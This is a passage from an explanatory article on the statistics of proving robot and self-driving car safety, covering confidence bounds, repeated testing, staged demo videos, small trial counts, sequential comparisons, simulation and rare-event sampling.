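A δ of 0.05 means that the developers have at most a 5% chance of getting data that lead them to a false bound. This chance has no fixed relation to the crash rate they are bounding, so a δ of 0.05 does not mean that the car crashes on 5% of its trips. After 2,995 trials without a failure, for example, the company can claim a failure probability of at most 0.1% with δ = 0.05.

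Thomas and colleagues describe δ as limiting the probability of "undesirable behavior". They mean the probability that the algorithm returns a policy that breaks the user's limit, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean one bad event. Their example is a policy that sets insulin doses for a person with type 1 diabetes. In their reinforcement-learning method, g is the difference between the new policy's expected value and the old policy's. Suppose the user counts days with dangerously low blood sugar, and the old policy produces them on 10% of days. A new policy with the same rate satisfies the limit. With δ = 0.05, the algorithm has at most a 5% chance of returning a policy with a higher rate.

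*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) gives "the probability of causing harm should be at most 5%" as an example of a limit that a user might set in such a method. That 5% belongs in g, and the user must still choose δ separately. (The paper's own conformal guarantees are of a different type, on average over data sets.)

A bound can also be wrong without the car being dangerous, as Tangri and Calliess (2026) point out in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*. If a merging policy truly averages 11.5 and unlucky data put its lower bound at 11.8, the bound is wrong, but the policy is still above the floor of 11. Bad policies are therefore approved no more often than bounds are wrong. A failed test doesn't show that a policy is bad, since a good policy with only 20 trials will usually fail a strict test.

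### The price of trying again

The guarantee covers one test. If a company tests twenty unsafe candidates independently at δ = 0.05, and each has the full 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A team that keeps adjusting its policy until one version passes may therefore end up with an unsafe policy that passed by luck, even if it ran every test correctly. Tests that share data are not independent, and the general upper limit on the chance of at least one such error is the sum of the tests' error rates. The 2015 paper gives the case of two candidates tested on the same data, where the error rate can reach 2δ. For twenty candidates at δ = 0.05, the limit is 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

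Vincent and colleagues use an example of 100 identical policies to explain the problem. Each policy gets its own rollouts and its own bound, and the developer picks the policy with the best bound. Since the policies are identical, the best bound simply comes from the luckiest rollouts. They then tested a realistic case in which a simulated robot hand had to flip an egg of uncertain weight and friction. They ran each of 20 motion plans 30 times and selected the plan with the best bound at δ = 0.2. Across 500 repetitions of the experiment, the selected bound held less than the intended 80% of the time.

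Their remedy is to test each of m candidates at the stricter level 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m), the Šidák correction. With twenty candidates and an overall δ of 0.05, each test is run at a level of about 0.26%. Each candidate then needs 594 failure-free trials instead of 299 to show a failure probability of at most 1%. With the correction, the bound for the robot hand held as often as its stated confidence level required.

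A company that updates its cars for years does not know m in advance. Tangri and Calliess set one error budget for the system's whole life and divide it among the tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets half of the budget, the next a sixth, the next a twelfth, and so on, so that the shares never add up to more than the whole. With a lifetime budget of 5%, the twentieth test gets only 0.012%, and bounding the failure probability at 1% would then take 900 trials without a failure. Their full method lowers this number by passing a successful test's share on to later tests. It also uses a bound that holds at every sample size at once, because checking an ordinary bound after each trip and stopping at the first pass is another form of repeated testing.

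Reusing the same test set adds another problem, because developers learn from it. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, studied this in software agents that repeatedly modify a program for classifying forest cover. Each run had 200 rounds with up to eight proposed changes per round, all judged on one fixed set of examples. Under some existing procedures, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. The paper's method tells the agent only which change, if any, was accepted, and divides the allowed probability of error among all the sequences of decisions that could have occurred. It accepted no false improvements. The experiment did not involve robots, but a driving team faces a similar problem when it studies a policy's failures on a fixed set of test scenarios, adjusts the policy and reruns the same scenarios.

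### Confidence and belief

After 50 clean trips, a passenger may want to know how likely it is that this particular car is dangerous. The guarantees so far do not give that probability because they are frequentist, which means they describe how often a procedure errs over repeated data sets. A Bayesian analysis instead takes the data as given and assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates. It starts with a prior, which expresses what people believed about those rates before the test, and uses the data to update it to a posterior.

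Suppose that every candidate policy is either good, crashing on one trip in 1,000, or bad, crashing on one in ten. A candidate passes a test if it completes 50 trips without a crash, which a good policy does 95% of the time and a bad one 0.5% of the time. If 900 of 1,000 candidates are good, about 856 good candidates and fewer than one bad candidate will pass, so a candidate that passes is almost certainly good. If only one in 1,000 is good, about five bad candidates will pass for every good one that does, and a candidate that passes has an 84% probability of being bad. In both cases, the frequentist statement about a candidate that passes is that its failure probability is at most 5.8%, with 95% confidence.

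The two approaches can also produce nearly equal numbers. If the prior treats every failure probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after n clean trials the posterior probability that the true value exceeds x is (1 − x)ⁿ⁺¹. After 50 clean trials, there is a 95% posterior probability that the failure rate is below 5.7%, compared with the frequentist limit of 5.8%. The Bayesian can say that this car's failure rate is probably below the limit, but must assume that, before the trials, a car that crashes on nearly every trip was as plausible as one that almost never crashes.

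The frequentist guarantee needs no prior and holds whatever the true failure rate is, so it is easier to defend to a regulator who distrusts the developer's opinions. The Bayesian guarantee answers the passenger's question and can use evidence from similar cars, but an overly optimistic prior will make an unsafe car look safe. Bayesian REX, the algorithm from the Texas project, is open to the same objection because it starts with a prior over what the demonstrator wanted.

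## What do robot videos and a few dozen trials prove?

A video of a robot completing a task proves that the robot can do it, but gives almost no information about how often it succeeds. Suppose a policy succeeds one time in five and the company films ten takes. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the company has an 89% chance of getting at least one good take. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time is almost certain to produce one. The better policy is therefore only about 1.12 times as likely to produce a good take, so seeing one is little evidence that the robot is using the better policy.

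This would change if the company promised beforehand to film one take and publish it whatever happened. A success would then be 4.75 times as likely with the better policy. Even so, one success in one trial is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 5%.

Editing makes the problem worse. Suppose a robot clears a table in five steps and completes each step 60% of the time. It completes the whole job about 8% of the time, so ten unbroken takes have a 55% chance of including at least one full success. If the company instead films each step ten times and joins the best clips, it has a more than 99.9% chance of producing a video in which every step succeeds.

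### Staged and steered showcases

In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a Model X that seemed to drive itself through town. Elon Musk promoted it on Twitter as evidence that "Tesla drives itself". More than six years later, Reuters, in *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, reported sworn testimony by Ashok Elluswamy, the company's director of Autopilot software, in a lawsuit over a fatal 2018 crash. He testified that Tesla had staged the video to show abilities the system did not have, such as stopping at a red light and pulling away at a green one. The car followed a predetermined route, and human drivers intervened to take control, according to Boing Boing's *tesla exective admits 2016 self driving demo video was staged* (2023).

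Elluswamy defended the video by testifying that Tesla had intended to show what was possible, not to portray accurately what customers could get in 2016, according to Newser's *Engineer Says Tesla Self-Driving Video Was Staged* (2023). Even a selected take shows a real run of the policy on offer. Tesla's video did not, so it was no evidence about the cars Tesla was selling.

Remote control raises a similar difficulty, because viewers may credit the policy with the skill of a person off camera. In August 2026, a humanoid robot at the World Robot Conference in Beijing fell on its back and thrashed its arms and legs after its remote-control link reportedly failed. Several engineers tried to hold it down and seemed unable to switch it off at once, according to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026). NDTV does not report that the exhibitors had claimed the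 robot was acting by itself, but anyone who watched it before the link failed would have needed to know about the operator to judge the machine. Like a clip of a success, the clip of the fall proves only that such an event can happen. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from it without knowing how many hours similar robots ran at the show.

Some companies disclose that a person is controlling the robot. The Chinese company Unitree published a video of humanoids and said they were copying the movements of people who wore sensors on their arms, legs and torso. It also claimed that the robots' movements matched the operators' at a rate of up to 99.8%, but UA.NEWS's *Unitree Robotics' Chinese humanoid robot, the Embodied Avatar V3.0 Guardian* (2026) points out that the company did not disclose how it had calculated the figure. Clear labels may be less common than they should be. Token Runner's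 *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), a small website's check of ten videos from six robot makers, found three that were described as autonomous, all by the same company, and five with no statement either way. Ten videos are too few to characterize an industry, and the site checked what the makers claimed, not what the robots did.

### Fewer than fifty rollouts

A reported success rate is better evidence than a video because it includes the failures. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) found that robotics researchers commonly base such rates on fewer than 50 rollouts. They proposed bounding the whole distribution of performance, because an average can hide a long tail of poor runs.

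Let F(x) be the probability that a rollout scores x or less, and let F̂(x) be the share of the n recorded rollouts that did. A standard result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, implies that with probability at least 1 − δ (for δ up to one half),

F(x) ≤ F̂(x) + √(ln(1/δ)/2n) for every x at once

With 50 rollouts and 95% confidence, the margin is 17 percentage points. If five of the 50 rollouts score 60 or less, the developers can claim that at most about 27% of all rollouts would score that low. Because the bound covers every score at once, they can choose which score to worry about after seeing the data. If they had committed to 60 in advance, the Clopper–Pearson bound would have given a lower figure, about 20%. They can also use the same curve to bound the average and the worst 5% of rollouts. Vincent and colleagues use a somewhat tighter version of the inequality.

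For tasks that simply succeed or fail, one paper revives a rarely used bound that is tighter than Clopper–Pearson. Clopper–Pearson errs less often than its stated error rate, δ, because successes come in whole numbers. The tighter bound adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, which brings the error rate to exactly δ. After 50 successes in 50 trials, Clopper–Pearson gives a lower bound of 94.2% at 95% confidence. The randomized bound is never lower than that, but one time in twenty it comes out at 100%. Its error rate is still δ, but a safety engineer would have trouble defending a claim of perfection that depended on a random draw.

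Both bounds require developers to write down the number of rollouts and the rule for choosing starting conditions before testing begins. Even the light fading at sunset between rollouts can invalidate the guarantee.

### Seventeen successes in twenty

*SuperSuit* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a wearable device for recording demonstrations, gives more information than usual about a small test. The team trained a wheeled, two-armed robot and gave each policy 20 real trials per task. When the robot had to fetch two objects and put them in a box, the main policy succeeded 17 times, which they report as 85% with a 95% interval from 64% to 95%.

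This is a Wilson interval. It contains every success rate p that is close enough to the observed rate p̂ to satisfy

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The square root is the typical error of a rate from n trials if the true rate is p, so the interval leaves out rates that would make the observed result a surprise. The method relies on a bell-curve approximation, but uses it more carefully than the usual formula, which shrinks to zero width after a perfect record. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, which needs no approximation, is a little wider, from 62% to 97%.

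Chen and colleagues saved three versions of each policy at different points in training, called checkpoints, tested all three, and reported the best. They state that this biases the published rates upward, another source of error that the intervals do not account for. If three checkpoints each had a true success rate of 75% and their results were independent, the best of them would average 83% over 20 trials, and there would be a 53% chance that at least one reached 17 successes. The effect in the actual experiment was probably smaller because all the checkpoints faced the same scenes. Correcting for the choice among three checkpoints lowers the one-sided 95% lower bound for 17 successes in 20 from about 66% to about 60%.

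Twenty trials can be enough to detect a large difference. When Chen and colleagues changed how the policy represented arm movements, successes at stacking crates fell from 8, 8 and 7 at the three checkpoints to 1, 0 and 0, a drop that remained statistically significant after they corrected for the three comparisons. Twenty trials could not settle smaller differences. Policies trained mostly on demonstrations recorded without the robot succeeded at stacking crates in 8 of 20 trials, as did policies trained entirely on demonstrations given by remote control. The confidence interval for each rate runs from 22% to 61%. Chen and colleagues describe this result in their abstract as no change in quality, but acknowledge in their limitations that close counts do not establish equivalence.

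### How many trials a comparison needs

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 papers on robots with multi-fingered hands. Of these, 89 report an experiment on a real robot, but 19 of the 89 don't give the number of trials. Among the 39 that give the number of trials behind each reported rate, the most common number is 10. Abuelsamen, an independent researcher, used a language model to help read the papers and treats the counts as lower bounds because the survey may have missed figures that the papers gave.

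The table applies the Wilson formula to a robot that succeeds in 80% of its trials.

| Trials | Where this number comes from | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Commonest number in Abuelsamen's survey | 49% to 94% |
| 20 | Chen and colleagues | 58% to 92% |
| 50 | Toyota team, on real robots | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | Abuelsamen's recommendation | 71% to 87% |
| 200 | Toyota team, in simulation | 74% to 85% |

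The Toyota Research Institute team runs these numbers for each policy, task and condition. It randomizes the order of the policies and doesn't tell the people running the trials which one they are testing. The team warned that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise". RoboArena, a shared testing project, has collected thousands of rollouts in blind comparisons at seven institutions, but Abuelsamen notes that it reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy.

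Most papers are written to show that a new policy beats an old one, which is harder than measuring the success rate of either. If two policies both succeed 70% of the time, there is a more than one-in-five chance that 20 trials of each will show a gap of at least 20 percentage points. A published improvement of that size may therefore be due to luck.

Running the two policies from matched starting conditions helps, because a cup that is hard to reach is then hard for both. McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which one policy succeeds and the other fails. Let ψ be the share of such pairs and d the true difference in success rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% error level, the number of pairs must be about

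(1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − d²))² / d²

For a twenty-point difference and ψ = 0.3, this gives Abuelsamen's figure of 57 matched pairs. The policies would disagree in about 17 of them on average, with the better policy winning 14. The value of 0.3 is an assumption, because the literature does not report how often policies disagree. At ψ = 0.5, the number of pairs rises to 96.

Abuelsamen's full protocol would also test each policy on unfamiliar objects. Comparing two policies on three tasks would take 942 real rollouts, or about 16 hours at a minute each, not counting repairs and scoring. Nobody has yet tried the protocol, and the evaluation research behind it used simpler grippers or did not specify a hand.

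### Stopping a comparison early

A fixed number of trials is wasteful when one policy is obviously better. Yet a tester who checks an ordinary test after every trial, and stops at the first good result, will declare false winners too often. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, designed a test that allows a check after every pair of trials. It works like a gambler's account that opens with a balance of X = 1. After each pair of trials, the tester updates the balance:

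new X = old X × (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀))

Here r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, each between 0 and 1. The stake ξ, also between 0 and 1, may depend on earlier trials but not on the pair about to run. The tester declares the new policy better when X reaches 1/δ, which is 20 when the permitted error δ is 5%.

If the new policy is no better, r₁ − r₀ is zero or negative on average. X then cannot grow on average, whatever stakes the tester chooses, and its average when the tester stops is at most 1. Since X is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that it reaches 20 in at most one case in twenty. Ville's inequality makes this argument precise for a test with no fixed end. The chance that X ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the tester can check it as often as they like.

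With a stake of 0.5 and scores of only 0 or 1, each pair that the new policy wins multiplies X by 1.5, each loss halves it, and ties leave it unchanged. Eight wins without a loss are enough to stop. With a stake of 1, five wins would be enough, but a single loss would permanently reduce X to zero. Much of the paper's contribution is a method for choosing good stakes as the data come in.

If a policy is no better than the one it is compared with, the test favors it at most 5% of the time. Snyder and colleagues state the reverse in their theorem, a limit on the probability that a policy is no better once the test has favored it. Their proof supports only the first statement, because the second also depends on how many of the candidate policies were good to begin with.

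Snyder and colleagues tried the test on recorded data from the Toyota team. Five comparisons in simulation had used 2,000 rollouts, and the new test needed 598, or 70% fewer. On real robots, it needed 286 of 500. Part of this reduction came from scoring partial progress instead of only success or failure. With success-or-failure scores, the best sequential test needed 1,280 rollouts in simulation and 376 on real robots. One comparison in simulation and one on real robots remained undecided after all the trials had been used. The new test also separated all four policies they selected from RoboArena's data, so RoboArena had enough trials for those comparisons even though it published no intervals.

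Partial credit suits a robot that sets a breakfast table, where placing five of six items is better than placing none. It suits a merging car less well, because a car that crashes after completing 90% of a merge should not get 90% of the credit. The test also compares averages, so a policy may beat its predecessor and still be unsafe. Vincent and colleagues similarly object that ordinary comparison tests can identify the better policy without showing how good either one is. A tester who stops early must also report a confidence interval designed for early stopping, because an ordinary one assumes that the number of trials was fixed in advance.

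### Adding simulated trials

Simulated trials are cheap, but a simulator can be badly wrong about a particular task. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 trials in simulation and 47 of 50 on the real arm. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* describes a way to use the simulator without trusting it. The testers run the policy in n real situations and recreate each one in the simulator. They also run it in N further simulated situations, where N is much larger than n. Their estimate of the real success rate is

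average of the N simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the n pairs

Suppose the policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 extra simulated runs. In 50 matched pairs of simulated and real runs, it succeeds 39 times in simulation and 30 times in reality. The simulator therefore overestimates the success rate by 18 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 62%.

This narrows the interval only if the simulator predicts which individual trials will fail. With the real trials alone, the typical error of the estimate is 6.9 points. It would fall to 5.6 if all 30 real successes came in situations where the simulated robot had also succeeded. If the real and simulated outcomes were unrelated, it would rise to 9.2, because the correction would add the simulator's noise to the robot's. A simulator can therefore match the robot's overall success rate exactly and still be useless for this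 purpose.

In the paper's experiments with robot arms, the method needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials to produce a similar interval. It gave no reduction in an example where the simulation differed too much from reality. A cautious version reserves a quarter of the permitted error for an interval based on the real trials alone, which limits the loss if the simulator is poor. The guarantee holds for any simulator, as long as the testers draw all the situations at random from the same range and choose at random which of them to run on the real robot.

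### Choosing a policy without running it

Developers who train dozens of versions of a policy cannot try them all on a robot. A common shortcut is to set aside some expert demonstrations, compute each version's action at every recorded moment, and measure its squared difference from the expert's action. The version with the smallest typical error seems the safest choice.

*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether policies with lower error succeed more often, by measuring the success rates of 27 policy checkpoints in a simulator with 49 tasks. The checkpoint with the lowest error had a success rate 42.5 percentage points below the best one. Across all 27, the rank correlation between error and success was −0.61, where −1 would mean that error ranked the policies perfectly. The correlation was −1 among five versions that developers had trained for different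 lengths of time, but +0.90 among five trained on different amounts of data, which means that versions with lower error in that group generally succeeded less often.

Huang and colleagues explain the problem with a gripper that moves a bottle. The gripper must line up precisely with the neck of the bottle for a moment, but carrying the bottle takes much longer and many paths are equally good. Suppose carrying takes 90% of the time and grasping takes 10%. Policy C has an error of 1 while carrying and 4 while grasping, and policy D has errors of 2 and 0.5. C has the lower average error, 1.3 against 1.85, but D is more likely to pick up the bottle. The median error over all moments, which Huang and colleagues use, is also lower for C because the grasp is too short to affect it.

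To fix this, they have an AI model watch the recorded demonstrations and mark the critical moments, such as grasping and inserting, and they count errors only at those moments. They also process the predicted actions as the robot would when running, and allow for small differences in timing. Together, these changes improved the rank correlation to −0.87 and picked out the best of the 27 checkpoints. Counting errors only at critical moments produced most of the gain in correlation, but with that change alone the selected checkpoint was still 25.8 points below the best.

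On a real robot arm, the new measure identified the best policy in four of eight settings, compared with two for the ordinary error. When the task was to unplug a plug in unfamiliar surroundings, policies with lower error on either measure tended to perform worse. Different people had recorded the training and test demonstrations for that task, so a policy could score badly just for having a different style. Huang and colleagues recommend their measure for narrowing down similar versions of a policy, but do not claim it can replace trials on a robot. The measure evaluates each action in a situation the expert reached, whereas a robot acting on its own has to deal with the consequences of its earlier mistakes.

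## How much testing does it take to show that crashes are rare?

Road crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. An equally safe self-driving car would average about 92 million miles between deaths, so a few hundred test drives would not be enough to tell it apart from a car with a death rate a thousand times higher. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a test fleet would have to drive to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

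### 275 million miles without a death

The best-known figure in the report follows from a Poisson model. This model assumes that every mile carries the same small risk of a death, λ, and that what happens on one mile has no effect on the others. The chance of exactly k deaths in n miles is then e^(−λn)(λn)ᵏ/k!, which for k = 0 reduces to

Pr(no deaths in n miles) = e^(−λn)

As with the 50 clean trials, setting this probability equal to the permitted error δ gives the distance needed to rule out a death rate above λ:

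n = ln(1/δ) / λ

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, and dividing it by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock instead treat each mile as a separate pass-or-fail trial, which makes no practical difference when the risk per mile is this small. In their example, 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

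Even a very safe fleet could fail this test. A fleet with half the human death rate has a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance. If one death occurs, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. When the report appeared, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves without a death. By the same formula, that record could rule out only death rates above 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate.

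Measuring the death rate takes much longer than putting an upper limit on it. The typical error in a count of x deaths is √x, so estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that means driving 8.8 billion miles.

Proving that the cars are better than people is harder still. Let λ₀ be the human rate and λ₁ the lower rate of the cars. For a test at 95% confidence that has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the distance is

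n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

If the cars are 20% safer, the required distance is 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the imaginary fleet. Accepting a 50% chance of detecting the improvement reduces the distance to 5 billion miles. If the cars are only 5% safer, the distance is 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock's journal version, published later in 2016, has the same figures, including those in this table.

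| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without an event to show a rate no higher than that | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

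A regulator could also set a lower bar and accept any car up to 20% worse than human drivers. If the cars were in fact 20% better, the difference to detect would be twice as large, and the test would need a quarter as many miles, about 2.8 billion.

The right-hand column suggests another way to save miles, which is to count crashes instead of deaths. Bishop (2016) proposed this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post on a system safety mailing list, because seat belts and air bags will protect people in driverless cars too. Using RAND's graph, he put the distance needed at about a million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year. But this assumes that crashes are about as deadly in driverless cars as in human-driven ones, which had one death per 174 reported crashes in 2013. If driverless cars crashed half as often but each crash was three times as likely to kill, they would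 pass a test on crashes while killing 50% more people per mile.

### Assumptions behind the mileage

The risk doesn't have to be the same on every mile. If rain doubles it on some miles, the result applies to the average risk over all the miles driven. Shared faults are a bigger problem, as they were for the taxi company. If a fleet had the same death rate as human drivers, but all its deaths came from rare faults that each killed ten people, it would have a 74% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, instead of 5%.

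The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same, although developers will want to fix the problems that testing reveals. Kalra and Paddock added this caveat in the journal version and noted that a changed car may need still more miles. If the 100-car fleet got new software every six weeks, each version would drive about 2.5 million miles, enough only to rule out death rates more than 100 times the human rate. The company could count miles driven with older versions if it knew that no update had made the car more dangerous, but it would need evidence for that too.

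The test miles have to resemble the miles the cars will drive later. Suppose the company tests on easy roads, where its cars' death rate is a fifth of what it will be in normal service. After 275 million miles without a death, it can claim only that the rate in service is below 5.45 deaths per 100 million miles, five times the human average. Human help also distorts the record. In 2016, test cars almost always had a trained operator ready to take over, so a clean record partly reflected the operator's skill. Developers can study each takeover and work out what the car would have done alone, but the result also depends on that reconstruction.

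Finally, the death rate for human drivers fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. If it kept falling at that pace during the 12.5-year test, it would end at about 0.80, and the fleet would need to drive about 370 million miles to show that it matches that rate.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before selling the cars. They recommended simulation and other test methods, pilot projects, and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. Driverless fleets have since driven far more than Google's cars had in 2016, but they did it by carrying passengers on public roads, so those miles could not have shown that crashes would be rare before the cars entered service.

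### Making dangerous situations common

Testing in simulation is safe, but ordinary simulation needs as many miles as road testing, and detailed simulators are slow. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial truck-driving system through 2,000 short simulated episodes, which took 26 hours and produced no collisions. At that speed, 10 million episodes would take 15 years on one machine.

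Rare-event simulation needs fewer runs because it simulates dangerous situations more often. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) aims to estimate the probability that a measure of safety falls below a threshold in ordinary traffic. It does this instead of trying to prove that the car always behaves correctly, because "correctly" is hard to define. For example, a car might have to run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck coming from behind.

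Importance sampling is the basic method. Let x stand for everything the simulator chooses at random in a run, such as the positions and actions of other drivers. Let P(x) be the probability of x in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in a test that makes dangerous situations more common. The testers draw n runs from q and estimate the failure probability as

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ 1[run i crashes] × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

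where 1[run i crashes] is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The ratio P/q is the run's weight. If the test makes a situation 5,000 times too common, each crash in that situation counts for one five-thousandth of a crash, so the average of the estimate stays correct.

Suppose that when the car merges from a slip road, another driver cuts in sharply in one merge out of 10,000, and the car crashes in a tenth of those merges and never otherwise. The true failure probability is one in 100,000, so there is a 90% chance that 10,000 ordinary simulated merges will include no crash at all. If testers instead make the other driver cut in during half of the runs, 10,000 runs produce about 5,000 cut-ins and 500 crashes. They give each crash a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, which is the true probability of a cut-in divided by its probability in the test. The estimate is 500 × 0.0002 / 10,000,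 or one in 100,000, with a typical error of about 4%. Ordinary simulation would need about 53 million runs for the same precision.

The estimate is correct on average only if q gives some chance to every situation that can cause a crash. Even then, a single study can be badly wrong. Suppose the car also crashes whenever there is a mattress on the road, which happens in one merge out of 100,000. The true failure probability is now two in 100,000. The testers haven't thought of mattresses, so the test doesn't make them any more common than they are in ordinary traffic. About 95% of such studies will report close to one in 100,000, half the true value, with a misleadingly small margin of error. In most of the others, one mattress crash with a weight of about 2 will raise the estimate to roughly ten times the true value. These few large overestimates offset the many underestimates, so the average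 over all studies is still correct.

Subset simulation avoids having to choose a good q in advance. As *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) explains, it splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones and multiplies their probabilities. For instance, the gap to the nearest car might shrink below five meters in one merge out of 100. In one out of 100 of those merges, it might shrink below one meter, and one in ten of the merges that close might end in a crash. The probability of a crash is then one in 100,000 per merge. Testers estimate each probability in the chain separately, generating new runs similar to those that came closest to a crash. This works best if danger builds up gradually, but a car that fails to detect the mattress may keep a wide gap to all other traffic until it crashes.

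### The curse of rarity

Importance sampling becomes much harder when a run includes many random choices, because the weights for all the choices multiply. Suppose a driver normally brakes at a certain point one time in ten, and the test raises this to one in two. If the braking has nothing to do with the crash, this change multiplies the number of runs needed by 1.64. Ten such changes multiply it by about 140, and thirty by nearly 3 million. On a busy street, dozens of road users make new choices several times a second.

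Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that this growth in complexity combines with the scarcity of dangerous events to cause a problem of its own. A neural network learns from an average over many examples, but only the rare dangerous ones contain much information about safety. Suppose these make up one example in 10ʳ. Under simplifying assumptions, Liu and Feng prove that

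variance using all examples ≥ 10ʳ × variance using only the dangerous ones

where the variance measures the noise in the direction the algorithm chooses for its next adjustment. With one dangerous example in a million, r is 6 and the noise is at least a million times greater. The problem also gets worse as the car improves, because it then gets into fewer dangerous situations to learn from. An earlier version of the paper, Liu and Feng (2022), adds that crashes alone are not enough, because the network also has to learn from near-misses in which the car avoided a crash.

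Both researchers had worked on an earlier attempt to solve the problem, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which trained simulated drivers to test a self-driving car. Almost all the simulated traffic behaves as it does in recordings of real driving, but at a dangerous moment a neural network sets the chance that the most threatening vehicle makes a hostile move, such as cutting in. The test changes few of the random choices, so the weights that correct for these changes stay manageable.

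The team trained this network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it more when the crash-rate estimate was less noisy. They discarded all moments that a danger measure rated as harmless. In a separate experiment whose only aim was to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. An ordinary learning algorithm that used all the data made no progress.

On a 400-meter stretch of simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed about once in 6 million ordinary runs. Estimating this rate to within 30% would take 190 million ordinary runs. With the trained traffic, it took an average of 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. The car crashed in about one in 310 of the trained runs, and after weighting, the results matched those from ordinary simulated traffic for each type of crash. On 25-kilometer trips, the method reduced the number of runs needed from 1.7 million to 1,800.

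Feng and colleagues also drove a real Lincoln sedan with open-source driving software around two empty test tracks, while a computer fed it simulated traffic. They needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, compared with more than 20 million ordinary runs on each. They call the method unbiased, by which they mean that its estimates match, on average, the crash rate in their ordinary simulated traffic. That traffic varied the roads and the movements of other vehicles but left out weather, so the estimates don't cover crashes in fog.

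More recent work extends importance sampling to other sources of rare events. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate estimates for engineering problems with failure probabilities from one in 100 to one in 100,000. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, consider failures that come from an agent's own random choices. For example, a driving policy that chooses its actions at random might accelerate one time in a million when it should brake. They change the network's parameters so that it takes the unwanted action more often, then weight the results to correct for the change. They tested this on more than 300 rare events, some as unlikely as one in a billion, and checked the results against independent estimates of each probability. Neither paper is about driving, and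 nobody has an independent estimate of a new car's crash rate to make the same check.

### Finding a crash versus measuring a crash rate

To fix a car, an engineer needs examples of how it fails, but a regulator needs to know how often it fails. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) calls the search for individual failures falsification, and notes that it usually covers only some of the ways a system can fail. These searches can also produce impressive percentages that are not crash rates.

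Warner and colleagues simulated a vehicle cutting in ahead of a truck, while artificial sensor errors shifted where the truck perceived that vehicle to be. After 2,000 runs with random errors produced no collisions, they used two methods to search for errors that would cause one. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary to choose errors that cause a crash, favoring likely ones. It caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. The other method repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far, and it caused collisions in 3.1% of 300 runs.

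The stress test's 94.6% measures how well the adversary had learned to cause crashes, and the truck itself could be very safe. The adversary also tended to repeat the same kind of failure, using sensor errors that were much less likely than those from the other method. If the 2,000 random runs are independent, the collision rate is at most 0.15% with 95% confidence, but only for the simulated cut-in with the assumed sensor errors. Warner and colleagues chose an error distribution meant to represent the worst sensor that would still meet a safety requirement, and did not measure the errors on a real truck.

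The searches still helped the engineers. When the team moved the cut-in five meters closer or farther away, the trained adversary caused a collision in all 100 runs at each distance. These results suggest a general weakness in how the truck handles such errors. They also show that a truck can complete 2,000 random runs without a crash and still have failures that an adversary can reliably reproduce.

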